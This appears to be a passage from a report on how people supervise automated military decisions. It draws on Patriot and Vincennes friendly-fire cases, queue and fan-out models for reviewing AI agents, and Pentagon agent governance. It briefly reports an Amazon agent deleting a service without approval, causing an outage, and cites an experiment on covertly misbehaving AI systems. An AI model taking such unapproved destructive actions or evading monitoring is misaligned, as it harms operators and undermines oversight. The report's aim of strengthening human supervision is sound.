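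Air defence has the longest history of responses at this speed. The Patriot missile system has both an automatic and a semi-automatic mode, according to an essay for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) by John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably stopped every one. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, according to the public summary of a classified study by the Defense Science Board (2005).

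The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives enough detail to separate three things:

- What the system showed. The radar display carried the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The aircraft had not answered the "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, an automatic radio challenge to which friendly aircraft reply with a code.
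- What the crew believed. They thought a missile was about to hit them, had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. They followed the rules in force.
- How people had set up the system. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq was known to have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

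The inquiry describes the battery as "autonomous", but the word refers to its weak link with headquarters. The crew launched the missile.

US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's IFF equipment and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that an IFF reply would have prevented the loss, but it listed the faulty equipment as one of eight contributory factors. The longer list is more useful to anyone setting up automation, because equipment will sometimes fail and the other seven factors determined what happened when it did. The fault was probably a loss of power that gave the Tornado's crew no warning, so they had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF.

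On 2 April, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the aircraft for a missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) cites Central Command's finding that the matching reports made all three groups "increasingly confident". The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, and the pilot died. Central Command's summary does not explain why the aircraft looked like a missile.

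Friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the 30 days that the Defense Science Board examined. If the software had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements by US units, or 18%. A crew deciding whether to trust an alarm needs something like that figure. A pilot judging the danger of a flight needs the rate of losses per flight, which was two in 41,000, or about one in 20,000.

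Operational tests had already shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. According to Hawley, this information was never included in the operators' training, which the Army's inquiry criticised for emphasising "rote drills". Officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

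The Defense Science Board accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system. But it objected that Patriot still worked this way when it faced only nine missiles among thousands of friendly flights, and it recommended giving operators more control. More control would help only if operators also had better information. In both cases, people took part in the decision to fire, but most of what they knew about the target came from the systems that had misclassified it.

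### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, displays and weapons.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and the comments of his superiors. Fogarty's team compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's accounts.

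| | Data tapes | Crew's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing all the way, to 13,500 feet when the missile hit | Descending as it came closer; several people recalled about 7,800 feet |
| Speed near the end | About 380 knots | 445 knots, according to one operator |
| IFF reply | Only a type that civilian and military aircraft both use | A military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

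The false code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. An operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the area that the IFF equipment searched for replies did not follow the aircraft automatically and stayed near the airfield. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague put that label beside the aircraft on a large screen. Fogarty's medical advisers thought that stress then led crew members to fit new information to what they expected, which the advisers called "scenario fulfillment".

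The large screens could not show height in real time, but individual consoles could. The captain's air-defence adviser had one in front of him, and General George Crist, who headed Central Command, wrote that a quick look at it would have shown the aircraft climbing. The adviser testified that he had relied on people he knew to be reliable, not on the data. The captain had also reorganised his team to seat this experienced officer beside him. A less experienced officer took over as coordinator, and in Crist's view the ship lost a second check on the reports.

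The inquiry does not support the common claim that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew ignored it. Aegis measured the height, speed and IFF reply correctly, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that it had never been able to identify aircraft types and that this remained a matter for human judgement. An operator gave the airliner its first label, "unknown-assumed enemy". Aegis did not fire by itself, since the captain turned the firing key. The public version of the inquiry is blank under the heading for combat-system settings, so it does not show which other functions were automatic.

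About seven minutes passed between the ship's first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire. The captain knew of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, but he was focused mostly on the gunboats and had less than a minute to make the final decision. The first report that the airliner was descending came 20 to 30 seconds before he decided. Looking at a console takes a few seconds, so there was time to check the report if someone had been clearly assigned to do it.

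The officers disagreed about whether a check would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought the report probably had not decided the matter, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered warnings and was presumed hostile until proven otherwise. If Crowe was right, that presumption mattered more than the error about altitude.

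The airliner and the Tornado both came under suspicion partly because they did not reply. The airliner's pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the emergency frequency, and the Tornado's equipment had failed. Before treating silence as a sign of hostility, a staff should find out how often harmless aircraft or computers fail to answer. A laptop may fail to respond to a security check because it is infected or because its battery is flat.

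The tapes also corrected the first official account, in which Crowe said the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor (Los Angeles Times, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*). But investigators could not extract data from the display system, so they could not establish what the captain and his closest advisers had done at their consoles. A record of an automated decision should include what people had on their screens and which controls they used.

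Faulty automatic identification was again an issue in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 and narrowly missed a second. Operators who had just come on duty did not know that the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) attributes the error to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Navy investigators nevertheless found that the commanding officer's decision was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given what he knew, as Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports.

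Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes reports of possible friendly fire passing through command channels while the ship could still launch missiles. Someone also called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. A stop command should therefore go straight to the person or program that controls the action. Each shift should also tell the next which equipment is faulty.

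### Network defence in 2026

US Army Cyber Command, which operates and defends Army networks, is deciding how much its AI agents may do alone. Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that a human was still in the loop for all of the agents' work. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports that people watch the agents perform routine tasks before a governance board decides whether an agent may do a given task unsupervised. Every team of agents checks in with a human team each day.

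Daily contact suits long analyses. Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. Daily contact would be useless as a check on isolating a laptop within 40 seconds, because an analyst would have to approve that individual action. Eubank did not say whether the agents isolate computers at all, or how long people take to approve the agents' actions.

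Extending the agent's freedom one task at a time, after watching it work, is sensible. The board could also set a time budget for each task. If human review fits within that budget, the board can keep requiring approval and track how often people change the agent's decisions. If review doesn't fit, the board needs evidence of good behaviour under supervision and also needs to know what the agent will do when it reaches its cap, when it loses communications and after it receives a stop command.

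### Whether a veto is enough

When threats move too fast for routine approval, some writers favour giving humans a veto. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) argues for "human authority at machine speed". Its argument relies on SYNTHComm, a model that Annett and Giordano also describe in another essay. In this model, commanders move between approval, a veto and continuous influence over the machine's aims and thresholds. Neither essay reports a trial.

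Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, generally prefer that a person approve the machine's action before it is carried out. They argue that having to approve keeps operators engaged, whereas operators who step in only for exceptions may come to trust the machine too much. They would let the machine act without approval when almost no time remains. Both work for a company that designs military systems around their users. They propose experiments but report no results, and they acknowledge that their questions have no clear answers yet.

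In the laptop example, the analyst has 18 seconds whether the system needs approval to act or acts unless vetoed. If the review is late, the infection can spread under the approval rule, while the veto rule cuts off a laptop that may be healthy. A veto is therefore better when acting by mistake does less harm than waiting by mistake, but it gives the analyst no more time to find out whether the laptop is infected.

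Hypersonic weapons travel at more than five times the speed of sound and cover 100 kilometres in a minute or less. If the machine's steps take 50 seconds of that, an officer has at most ten seconds to decide. Few people could examine an unfamiliar contact that quickly, so giving the officer a veto over each response would provide little control.

The officer may still have information that the machine lacks, for example that friendly aircraft will return from the north at midnight. This information is most useful before any alarm, when the officer can turn off automatic responses in the north from 23:45 to 00:30, or set the automatic mode to lapse every ten minutes unless somebody renews it. After the Patriot losses, the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft as a similar protection. However, an enemy who learns of a corridor may use it.

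Earlier warnings can also give people more time. Cowen and Williams describe an uncrewed boat whose engine works increasingly hard to hold its position because seaweed has fouled the propeller. If the software compensates without reporting it, the operator learns of the problem only when the engine reaches its limit. They want the software to report that it is compensating and how fast the problem is growing. A network-defence program could likewise warn the staff that its rate of isolations has doubled in ten minutes, well before it reaches its cap.

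### How fast systems fail together

In the F/A-18 case, the two Patriot batteries were a weak check on each other because they were tracking the same aircraft with the same type of system. The pilot's flight plan or a report from another kind of sensor would have been a better check.

Local caps can also fail when headquarters share a fault. Suppose fifty headquarters install the same faulty update, and each allows its program to isolate 40 laptops a day. Together, the programs can cut off 2,000 healthy laptops a day without any of them exceeding its limit. The force therefore also needs an overall cap, and should install updates at a few headquarters first. These precautions would delay some of the protection during a real attack.

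Programs can also react to one another. Suppose one program isolates a laptop, and another, which looks for computers that suddenly go silent, takes the silence for an attack and isolates the laptop's neighbours. The neighbours then go silent too. Let *k* be the average number of further isolations that each one causes. If *k* is below 1, the chain dies out after an average total of

1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

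laptops, which is two when *k* is 0.5 and ten when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1.2, the average total reaches 26 after ten rounds and 187 after twenty. At five seconds a round, twenty rounds take 100 seconds. Each program might pass every test on its own, because the fault appears only when they run together.

The staff could have the first program label its isolations so that the second ignores them, or make both programs share one cap. They could also add a pause after the first few rounds, long enough for a person to look. An intruder who can forge the label, however, can hide real attacks. Opposing forces have a harder problem, because their systems react to each other's warning signs but will not share a label or a cap.

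### When faster is better

Annett expects the speed of decisions to be decisive in military competition, but gives no measurements. The air-defence cases show that faster decisions can be worse. The British inquiry found that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. Fogarty similarly observed that US naval weapons often reacted faster than sensors could evaluate a target.

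Speeding up one step also speeds up the whole process less when the steps around it stay slow. Suppose a monthly meeting has to approve the analysis that Eubank's agent completes in two days instead of six months. The analysis is about 90 times faster, but with an average wait of 15 days for the meeting, the total time falls from about 195 days to 17, which is only about 11 times faster. Improving the agent further could save at most two days, while holding the meeting weekly would save more than eleven. *From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021), a study of Australian officers' attitudes to automation, likewise points out that new technology usually requires changes in doctrine and organisation.

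Faster machines are most clearly useful when they give people more time. Crowe considered the extra time one of Aegis's main advantages, because the system's long-range radar gave operators longer to gather data and think, although Vincennes lost much of that benefit by operating close to an airfield. In the laptop example, cutting the machine's steps from 22 seconds to 10 would leave 30 seconds for review, enough for one analyst to check both alerts. The staff could instead use the 12 seconds saved to isolate laptops sooner, but that would gain nothing if the infection still took 40 seconds to reach the file store.

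## Supervising many automated decisions at once

An officer who can check one draft order carefully may be unable to supervise a dozen AI agents that produce drafts all day. In a single headquarters, some agents might draft supply orders, while others summarize unit reports or list options for moving trucks. Engineers call the officer's job supervisory control. A person gives a computer its task and occasionally adjusts or interrupts it, while the computer handles the details.

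### Who does what

Sheridan divides supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. A headquarters can group these into four steps and assign someone to each.

| Step | Who does it | With a supply agent |
|---|---|---|
| Set the task | The commander sets priorities; the logistics officer writes the instructions and operating limits | Draft orders from two supply points until Sunday |
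| Watch | The duty officer | Follow the queue of drafts, the running total of shells and the share of drafts that people change |
| Intervene | The duty officer stops the agent; a planner writes the order by hand | Hold every draft that uses a closed bridge |
| Learn | The agent's owner, the officer responsible for keeping it fit for use | Correct the map, test the agent on old cases and tell its users |

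When drafts pile up, an officer can easily correct them without diagnosing the cause of the errors. Suppose five drafts send trucks over a bridge that closed this morning. If the officer corrects all five but doesn't update the map, the sixth draft will also use the bridge.

In *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams*, Hinote (2024), a retired US Air Force general, mainly emphasizes watching and intervening. Hinote wants staffs to notice when software departs from the commander's intent and to correct it while it keeps running, because falling back on people alone would slow the operation and leave the unit worse off. In one of the paper's examples, software uses up scarce weapons too quickly because it miscalculates the chance of success. A running total of the weapons used would reveal the problem. Correcting software while it runs is sensible for supply drafts, but if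 the action is hard to undo, the staff should stop the software first.

### How many agents one person can run

Robotics researchers estimate this number with a measure called fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive from the share of a person's time that each machine takes up. Let *N* be the time a machine can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and *A* the attention it then needs. One person can run

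*N* ÷ *A* + 1

machines. An agent that runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute takes up a tenth of the officer's time, so the officer can run ten. The extra 1 in the formula is the agent that the officer is dealing with while the other nine run.

Ten is an upper limit because the formula holds only if the agents need help one at a time and the officer turns to each at exactly the right moment. If three agents need help at once, two have to wait. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the usual model also leaves out false alarms. If each agent raises one false alarm every ten minutes and the officer takes a minute to dismiss it, each agent needs twice the attention, so the officer can run only five.

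Waiting can have as large an effect. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) simulated one person supervising several uncrewed aircraft. Including waiting times cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even in a highly automated system where operators dealt only with exceptions, capacity fell by 36%. If the same percentages applied to the ten agents, the officer could run about three in the worst case and six when handling only exceptions.

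The number of agents an officer can supervise also depends on how long the officer expects each one to work without help. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates the time a robot can work by itself from the time its operator thinks it can, and finds that the two most common earlier formulas overestimate how many robots one operator can handle. If an agent can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, an officer who expects it to last only four minutes will check it too often and can run five agents instead of ten. An officer who expects it to last fifteen minutes will leave it without help for six.

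Giving agents more freedom does not always let one person supervise more of them. Olsen and Goodrich warn that an agent able to run for longer may also need longer instructions. If an agent runs for 30 minutes but takes six minutes to instruct, one person can run six of them, compared with ten simpler agents.

These formulas come from work with robots, which often stop visibly when they have a problem. A drafting agent may keep working despite a problem, so the staff have to base *N* on its error record.

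### When drafts wait for review

If people have to review the agents' drafts, the drafts form a queue. The reviewer's load is the number of cases arriving per hour multiplied by the average review time in hours. If reviews take one minute each, 40 cases an hour make a load of 40 ÷ 60, or 67%.

The simplest model has one reviewer, random arrivals and review times that vary widely around their average. In that model, the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

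review time ÷ (1 − load).

| Cases an hour | Load | Average time, including waiting | Cases that take over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 67% | 3 minutes | Almost none |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes | 5% |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes | 22% |
| 60 | 100% | Grows without limit | A growing share |

At 40 cases an hour, the reviewing officer is free for a third of the time, which leaves room to handle a sudden burst of drafts. The last column matters if orders go out after 30 minutes unless somebody vetoes them. At 57 cases an hour, more than a fifth of the orders would go out before the officer had finished reading them, even though nobody had decided to skip the review.

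*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait for review with the time people have to undo the action. If the wait is longer, the organisation has to add reviewers, send fewer cases for review or forbid that kind of action. The design also refuses an action by default when nobody can review it in time. Comparing averages is too lenient because many cases take longer than the average. At 54 cases an hour, the average is ten minutes, but 22% of cases take more than fifteen.

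Reviewing is harder in a real headquarters than in the model, because unit reports tend to arrive together on the hour and reviewers get tired. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models a similar queue, assumes that human review is perfect and constant. It suggests that later research include fatigue, since sending people more cases might then make their reviews both later and worse. A tired reviewer may also keep up by reading less of each draft. The queue would stay short, so the duty officer should track the time spent per review and the number of corrections as well as the length of the queue.

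*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes automatically narrowing what the agent may do, or adding a second approver, when too many cases arrive at once. With a second approver, two people read each case, which worsens the overload unless the headquarters has somebody free. Narrowing the agent's task helps only if the agent then produces fewer drafts. If the excluded work goes to the same officer in another form, the queue is as long as before.

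### Why most alerts are false

A headquarters can shorten the queue by having software flag doubtful decisions and let the rest through. Suppose agents make 1,000 decisions, of which 10 are wrong, and the software flags 90% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the correct ones. The officer then receives about 59 alerts, of which nine are for wrong decisions and about 50 are for correct ones.

The alarm is fairly accurate, but about 85% of its alerts are false because correct decisions far outnumber wrong ones. Reducing false alerts would help more than catching all ten errors, which would still leave only 10 real alerts in about 60.

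| Situation | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day, 10 errors | 9 | About 50 | 15% |
| Quiet day, false flags cut from 5% to 1% | 9 | About 10 | 48% |
| River crossing, 100 errors | 90 | 45 | 67% |

The last row uses the original alarm on a day when the agents' data are out of date and a tenth of their decisions are wrong. Two alerts in three are now real. Officers who have learned over a month of quiet days that alerts are usually false may dismiss the real ones. The staff can guard against this by telling the officers when conditions have changed and roughly what share of alerts to expect to be real.

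The officer also has to remember that the tenth error on the quiet day is unflagged, among about 940 other decisions, so anyone who reads only the alerts will miss it.

### Where to spend scarce attention

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes overseeing many agents as a problem of dividing human attention. Suppose an officer has 100 minutes a day for the same 1,000 decisions, and each takes one minute to review properly.

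| Method | What 100 minutes buys | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | Six seconds for each decision | Any error that takes longer to see |
| Review by stakes | The 100 decisions that could do the most harm | Small errors that add up, and large risks with a low rating |
| Random sampling | 100 decisions picked by lot | About nine of the ten errors |
| Second independent check | All 58 or so alerts from the alarm, with time left over | Errors that the alarm shares with the agents |
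| Slow the machine to half speed | Twelve seconds for each of 500 decisions | Errors that take longer to see; some work also arrives late |

Reviewing every automated decision is probably a poor use of people's time, even if it sounds safest. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which sending selected cases to people raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with blanket oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The experiment tested AI systems that misbehaved covertly in a test setting, so the figure may not carry over to supply orders. Selective review probably still helps there, because a person with a fixed amount of time has less for each case as the number of cases grows.

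Random sampling finds few individual errors. A sample of 100 decisions has about a 35% chance of containing none of the ten errors. Sampling is useful for measuring how often the agents go wrong, including in ways that no alarm is designed to detect. If a new fault spoiled 5% of all decisions, the first day's sample would almost certainly contain an example.

The second check has to use different data, for the same reason that one Patriot battery was a weak check on another. A phone call to the supply point might catch a stock error that a second program reading the same figures would miss.

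Slowing the agents shortens the queue. Halving the arrivals from 54 an hour to 27 cuts the average time from ten minutes to under two. But Olsen and Goodrich note that a slower robot can go unattended for longer only because it takes longer to reach an obstacle, and that its performance on the task drops. Slowing the agents makes most sense for an hour or two, while someone finds out what is wrong.

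*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends layers of oversight, in which people review overall results for most decisions and approve individual ones when the stakes are high. It warns that individual approval turns into rubber-stamping at high volume, and that reviewing overall results is slow to reveal harm to individuals. The officer could spend 58 minutes on the alerts, 22 on the unflagged decisions with the highest stakes and 20 on a random sample of the rest. The random sample would probably take weeks to include an error that the alarm missed, because the alarm misses only one a day. But if a fault made 5% of the unflagged decisions wrong, the sample would have a 64% chance of including one of them on the first day and a 95% chance within three days.

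### Managing agents from day to day

People can build agents faster than anyone can arrange to supervise them. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* announced that all 3 million personnel could build agents on GenAI.mil without coding experience and share them with their teams for immediate use. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports that people built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks. Some of the most popular agents write drafts of after-action reports and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. A person is supposed to review each draft before submitting it.

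By mid-April users had run these agents 1.1 million times, and weekly use was about 180,000 sessions. That averages fewer than two sessions a week per agent, and since a popular agent can account for thousands, many of the others probably sat unused. An unused agent needs little attention until someone runs it a year later without updating its instructions.

Each agent should therefore have a named owner and a deputy, a stated purpose, a list of the data it may read and an expiry date. If the owner moves to another post and nobody takes over, the agent should stop. The entry should also list what the agent may do. Breaking Defense recounts a Financial Times report that an Amazon agent called Kiro caused a 13-hour outage when it chose to upgrade a software service by deleting it and starting again, which it could do without anyone's approval. An agent that drafts supply orders does not need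 the ability to send them or to delete the stock records it reads.

Pentagon officials told Breaking Defense that the platform's authorisation sets clear operational boundaries and meets rigorous security controls. Because that authorisation concerns the handling of unclassified information, the unit still has to find out for itself whether a particular agent's supply drafts are correct.

Nichols recommends qualifying agents task by task, as the armed forces do with people, because skill at one task doesn't reliably predict skill at another. In tests by the evaluation group METR, one model solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Similarly, a unit that has seen an agent write good supply orders knows little about how well the agent would check a list of qualified pilots.

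The model an agent runs on can also change. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the Pentagon added two companies' models to GenAI.mil on 31 August. It had dropped plans to add a third, Anthropic's Claude, after a dispute over limits on military use, and had ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. In late August a federal judge ruled the department's actions illegal. Units have no control over these decisions, and they may get little notice of smaller changes. For example, the Pentagon's digital and AI office announced on 23 June that a policy search tool would move to GenAI.mil three days later (CDAO, 2026).

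The same instructions may produce different drafts on another model. An owner who keeps 50 past cases, including some from unusual days, can run them on the new model before switching and see which drafts change.

Besides the inputs and times, the log should record the model version, the reviewer's name, how long the review took and any correction. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes making a named person accountable for each approval, so that others can trace careless approvals. The paper acknowledges that this cannot control how well that person judges. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds that escalation routes need set triggers, named people and response times. An instruction such as "contact the owner" is of little use if the owner is asleep and nobody has named a deputy.

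At each change of shift, the incoming officer needs to know which agents are running, which cases are waiting and when they expire, which data are doubtful, and what the previous shift switched off and why. Without the last item, somebody may restart an agent that was stopped deliberately.

Staff also need a rule for withdrawing an agent. One serious error may be enough, but if they count minor errors, they have to allow for chance. Suppose an agent drafts 100 orders a week and gets 1% wrong. If staff notice every error and withdraw the agent whenever it makes three in a week, they will withdraw it about four times a year even though its performance has not changed. If a fault raises its error rate to 3%, they have a 58% chance of withdrawing it in the first week. The unnecessary withdrawals are acceptable when a planner can take over for a day. While the agent is out of use, its owner can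 test it on unsent drafts. Somebody must also trace the agent's orders that were sent before the withdrawal.

Units get little central support for all this. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributes its figure to an official in September. A task force does help units, including the 82nd Airborne Division, to adopt the platform, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). For now, the units that build the agents will do most of the daily supervision.

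### Smaller staffs

The Pentagon is using more AI agents while its workforce shrinks. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), the defence official Jacob Glassman says that the department lost some very good people through a resignation programme, and that AI tools help those who remain. A short-handed team used GenAI.mil to write a report to Congress in about a week and told Glassman the report was its best in five years. The team was judging its own work, and Glassman does not expect "cold, hard metrics" for the gains in efficiency.

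Staff departures also leave fewer people to review automated decisions. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that view from an IT official at the US Agriculture Department. A headquarters in the middle of an operation cannot let a backlog wait, as a civilian agency often can.

The queue model gives an estimate of how much a second reviewer reduces delays. With 54 cases an hour and one-minute reviews, two officers sharing a queue finish each case an average of about 75 seconds after it arrives. Although each officer is free 55% of the time, removing one raises the average to ten minutes. If the river crossing raises arrivals to 66 an hour, the average with two officers is still less than a minute and a half. One officer would fall behind by six cases an hour and have 48 waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift.

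*Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, describes an experiment on spare capacity in which 48 people searched for simulated explosives, alone or in pairs. In the harder version, with 14 robots, pairs found only slightly more mines than people working alone, about 30 against 28. But each member of a pair answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and reported less mental effort. The researchers suggest that pairs found few extra mines because the remaining ones were harder to find. They then built a computer simulation in which two operators with five robots each outperformed one operator with ten, even after losing 20% to communication. The best amount of spare time depended on their assumptions, including that a robot's performance falls steadily while nobody attends to it, which may not be true of a drafting agent. For a headquarters, the experiment is better evidence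 than the simulation, because answering the commander's questions is part of the job.

A second officer can spend spare hours on work that can be dropped immediately, such as updating the agents' test cases. A smaller staff does bring savings where the work is steady and can wait.

Loss of skill takes longer to appear than a backlog. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs. People who approve request after request stop paying close attention. Experienced programmers supervising coding agents may trust that an agent will do what its plan says, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. Similarly, a supply officer might approve a form after checking only that every box contains a number. Much of the evidence the paper reviews comes from programming, essay writing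 and other office work, and it doesn't show how quickly supply planners would lose their skills.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend training reviewers to recognise fatigue, rotating them and keeping up their knowledge of the underlying work. Rotation will be the hardest of these for a headquarters that has already cut its staff, because it requires enough reviewers to take turns. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* found little evidence that the Pentagon was trying to keep its users sharp or even monitoring how AI affected them.

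A unit can do some of that monitoring itself by switching an agent off for a shift and having the staff do its work by hand. Suppose the agent drafts 54 orders an hour and a planner needs ten minutes to write one. Replacing the agent completely would take nine planners. A headquarters with two planners could write 12 orders an hour, if they still have the skill. The commander should decide which 12 orders take priority before the agent fails.

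## Testing machine advice and people's use of it

Running a shift without the supply agent shows what the planners can still do by hand. Before a headquarters relies on the agent, it also needs to know whether the agent's drafts are good, whether officers accept the good drafts and catch the bad ones, and whether officers and the agent write better orders together than either would alone. The results can be good on one of these questions and bad on another.

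Suppose 10% of the agent's draft orders are wrong, and the officers who review them correct half of the wrong ones but spoil 2% of the correct ones. About 6.8% of the orders that go out are then wrong, so the review helps. If a new version of the agent gets only 3% of its drafts wrong, and the officers correct and spoil drafts at the same rates as before, about 3.4% of the orders are wrong, slightly more than the 3% that would be wrong without review.

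To show whether it is worth requiring officers to approve an agent's drafts, a test has to measure what share of the drafts are wrong, what share of the wrong drafts officers catch, and what share of the correct drafts they spoil. It also has to measure how often officers make mistakes when they work without the agent. The US Air Force's recent trials mostly tested the machines' advice, while university experiments with soldiers and cadets have mostly tested what people do with advice.

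### The Air Force's DASH trials

Since April 2025 the Air Force has run a series of two-week trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Programmers watch crews of air battle managers, who direct aircraft during an operation, and then write software to help with one of the crews' decisions. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 such decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

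In DASH 2, an Air Force test in July 2025, software and human operators chose the best available weapon system for a task. Six companies, unnamed at the Air Force's request, took part along with a team of Air Force programmers. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told a reporter that the software produced ten plans in roughly 8 seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's plans would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives Claude's example of a plan that relied on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Claude thought two weeks was too little time to build in checks, and expected people to keep reviewing such plans for the foreseeable future.

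Other figures from the same trial do not match these.

| Who | Speed | Number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 8 seconds against 16 minutes, or 120 times as fast | 10 against 3 | Some plans unworkable |
| Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the trial | 16 times as fast | 30 times as many | Error rates similar to people's |
| An airman who took part | About 10 minutes without the software, "much faster" with it | | |

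The officers may have been describing different companies' software, or different parts of the task. None of the accounts describes the method of measurement, so a reader can conclude that the software was much faster than the crews, but not how much faster.

The number of options a program produces is a poor measure of how much it helps. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to read one program's output. The programs ranked their solutions, so a crew could look at just the top few. The most useful figure would be how often the top solution was workable, but the published accounts do not include it.

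In one company's case, a single correction would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. The programmers found the fault in these 20 problems, so the corrected program has to be tested on new ones to find out how good it is.

DASH 3, held in September 2025, required fuller plans that accounted for fuel, timing, routes and supporting aircraft. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software produced such plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best program's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

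This comparison is between the best of several machines and typical people, so some of the best machine's lead may be luck. Suppose seven programs each have a true success rate of 80%, and each tries 20 problems. The top score will be about 91% on average, although the program that earns it is no better than the others. A fair comparison would test the winner again on new problems, or compare the average program with the average crew and the best program with the best crew.

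Luck of this kind is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 48% and 97% unless the number of plans was very small, and the account does not give that number. It also leaves out the other programs' scores, who judged the plans, whether the judges knew which ones a machine had written, and how well people did with the software's help. A commander needs that last figure most, because the Air Force intends people to make the final decision.

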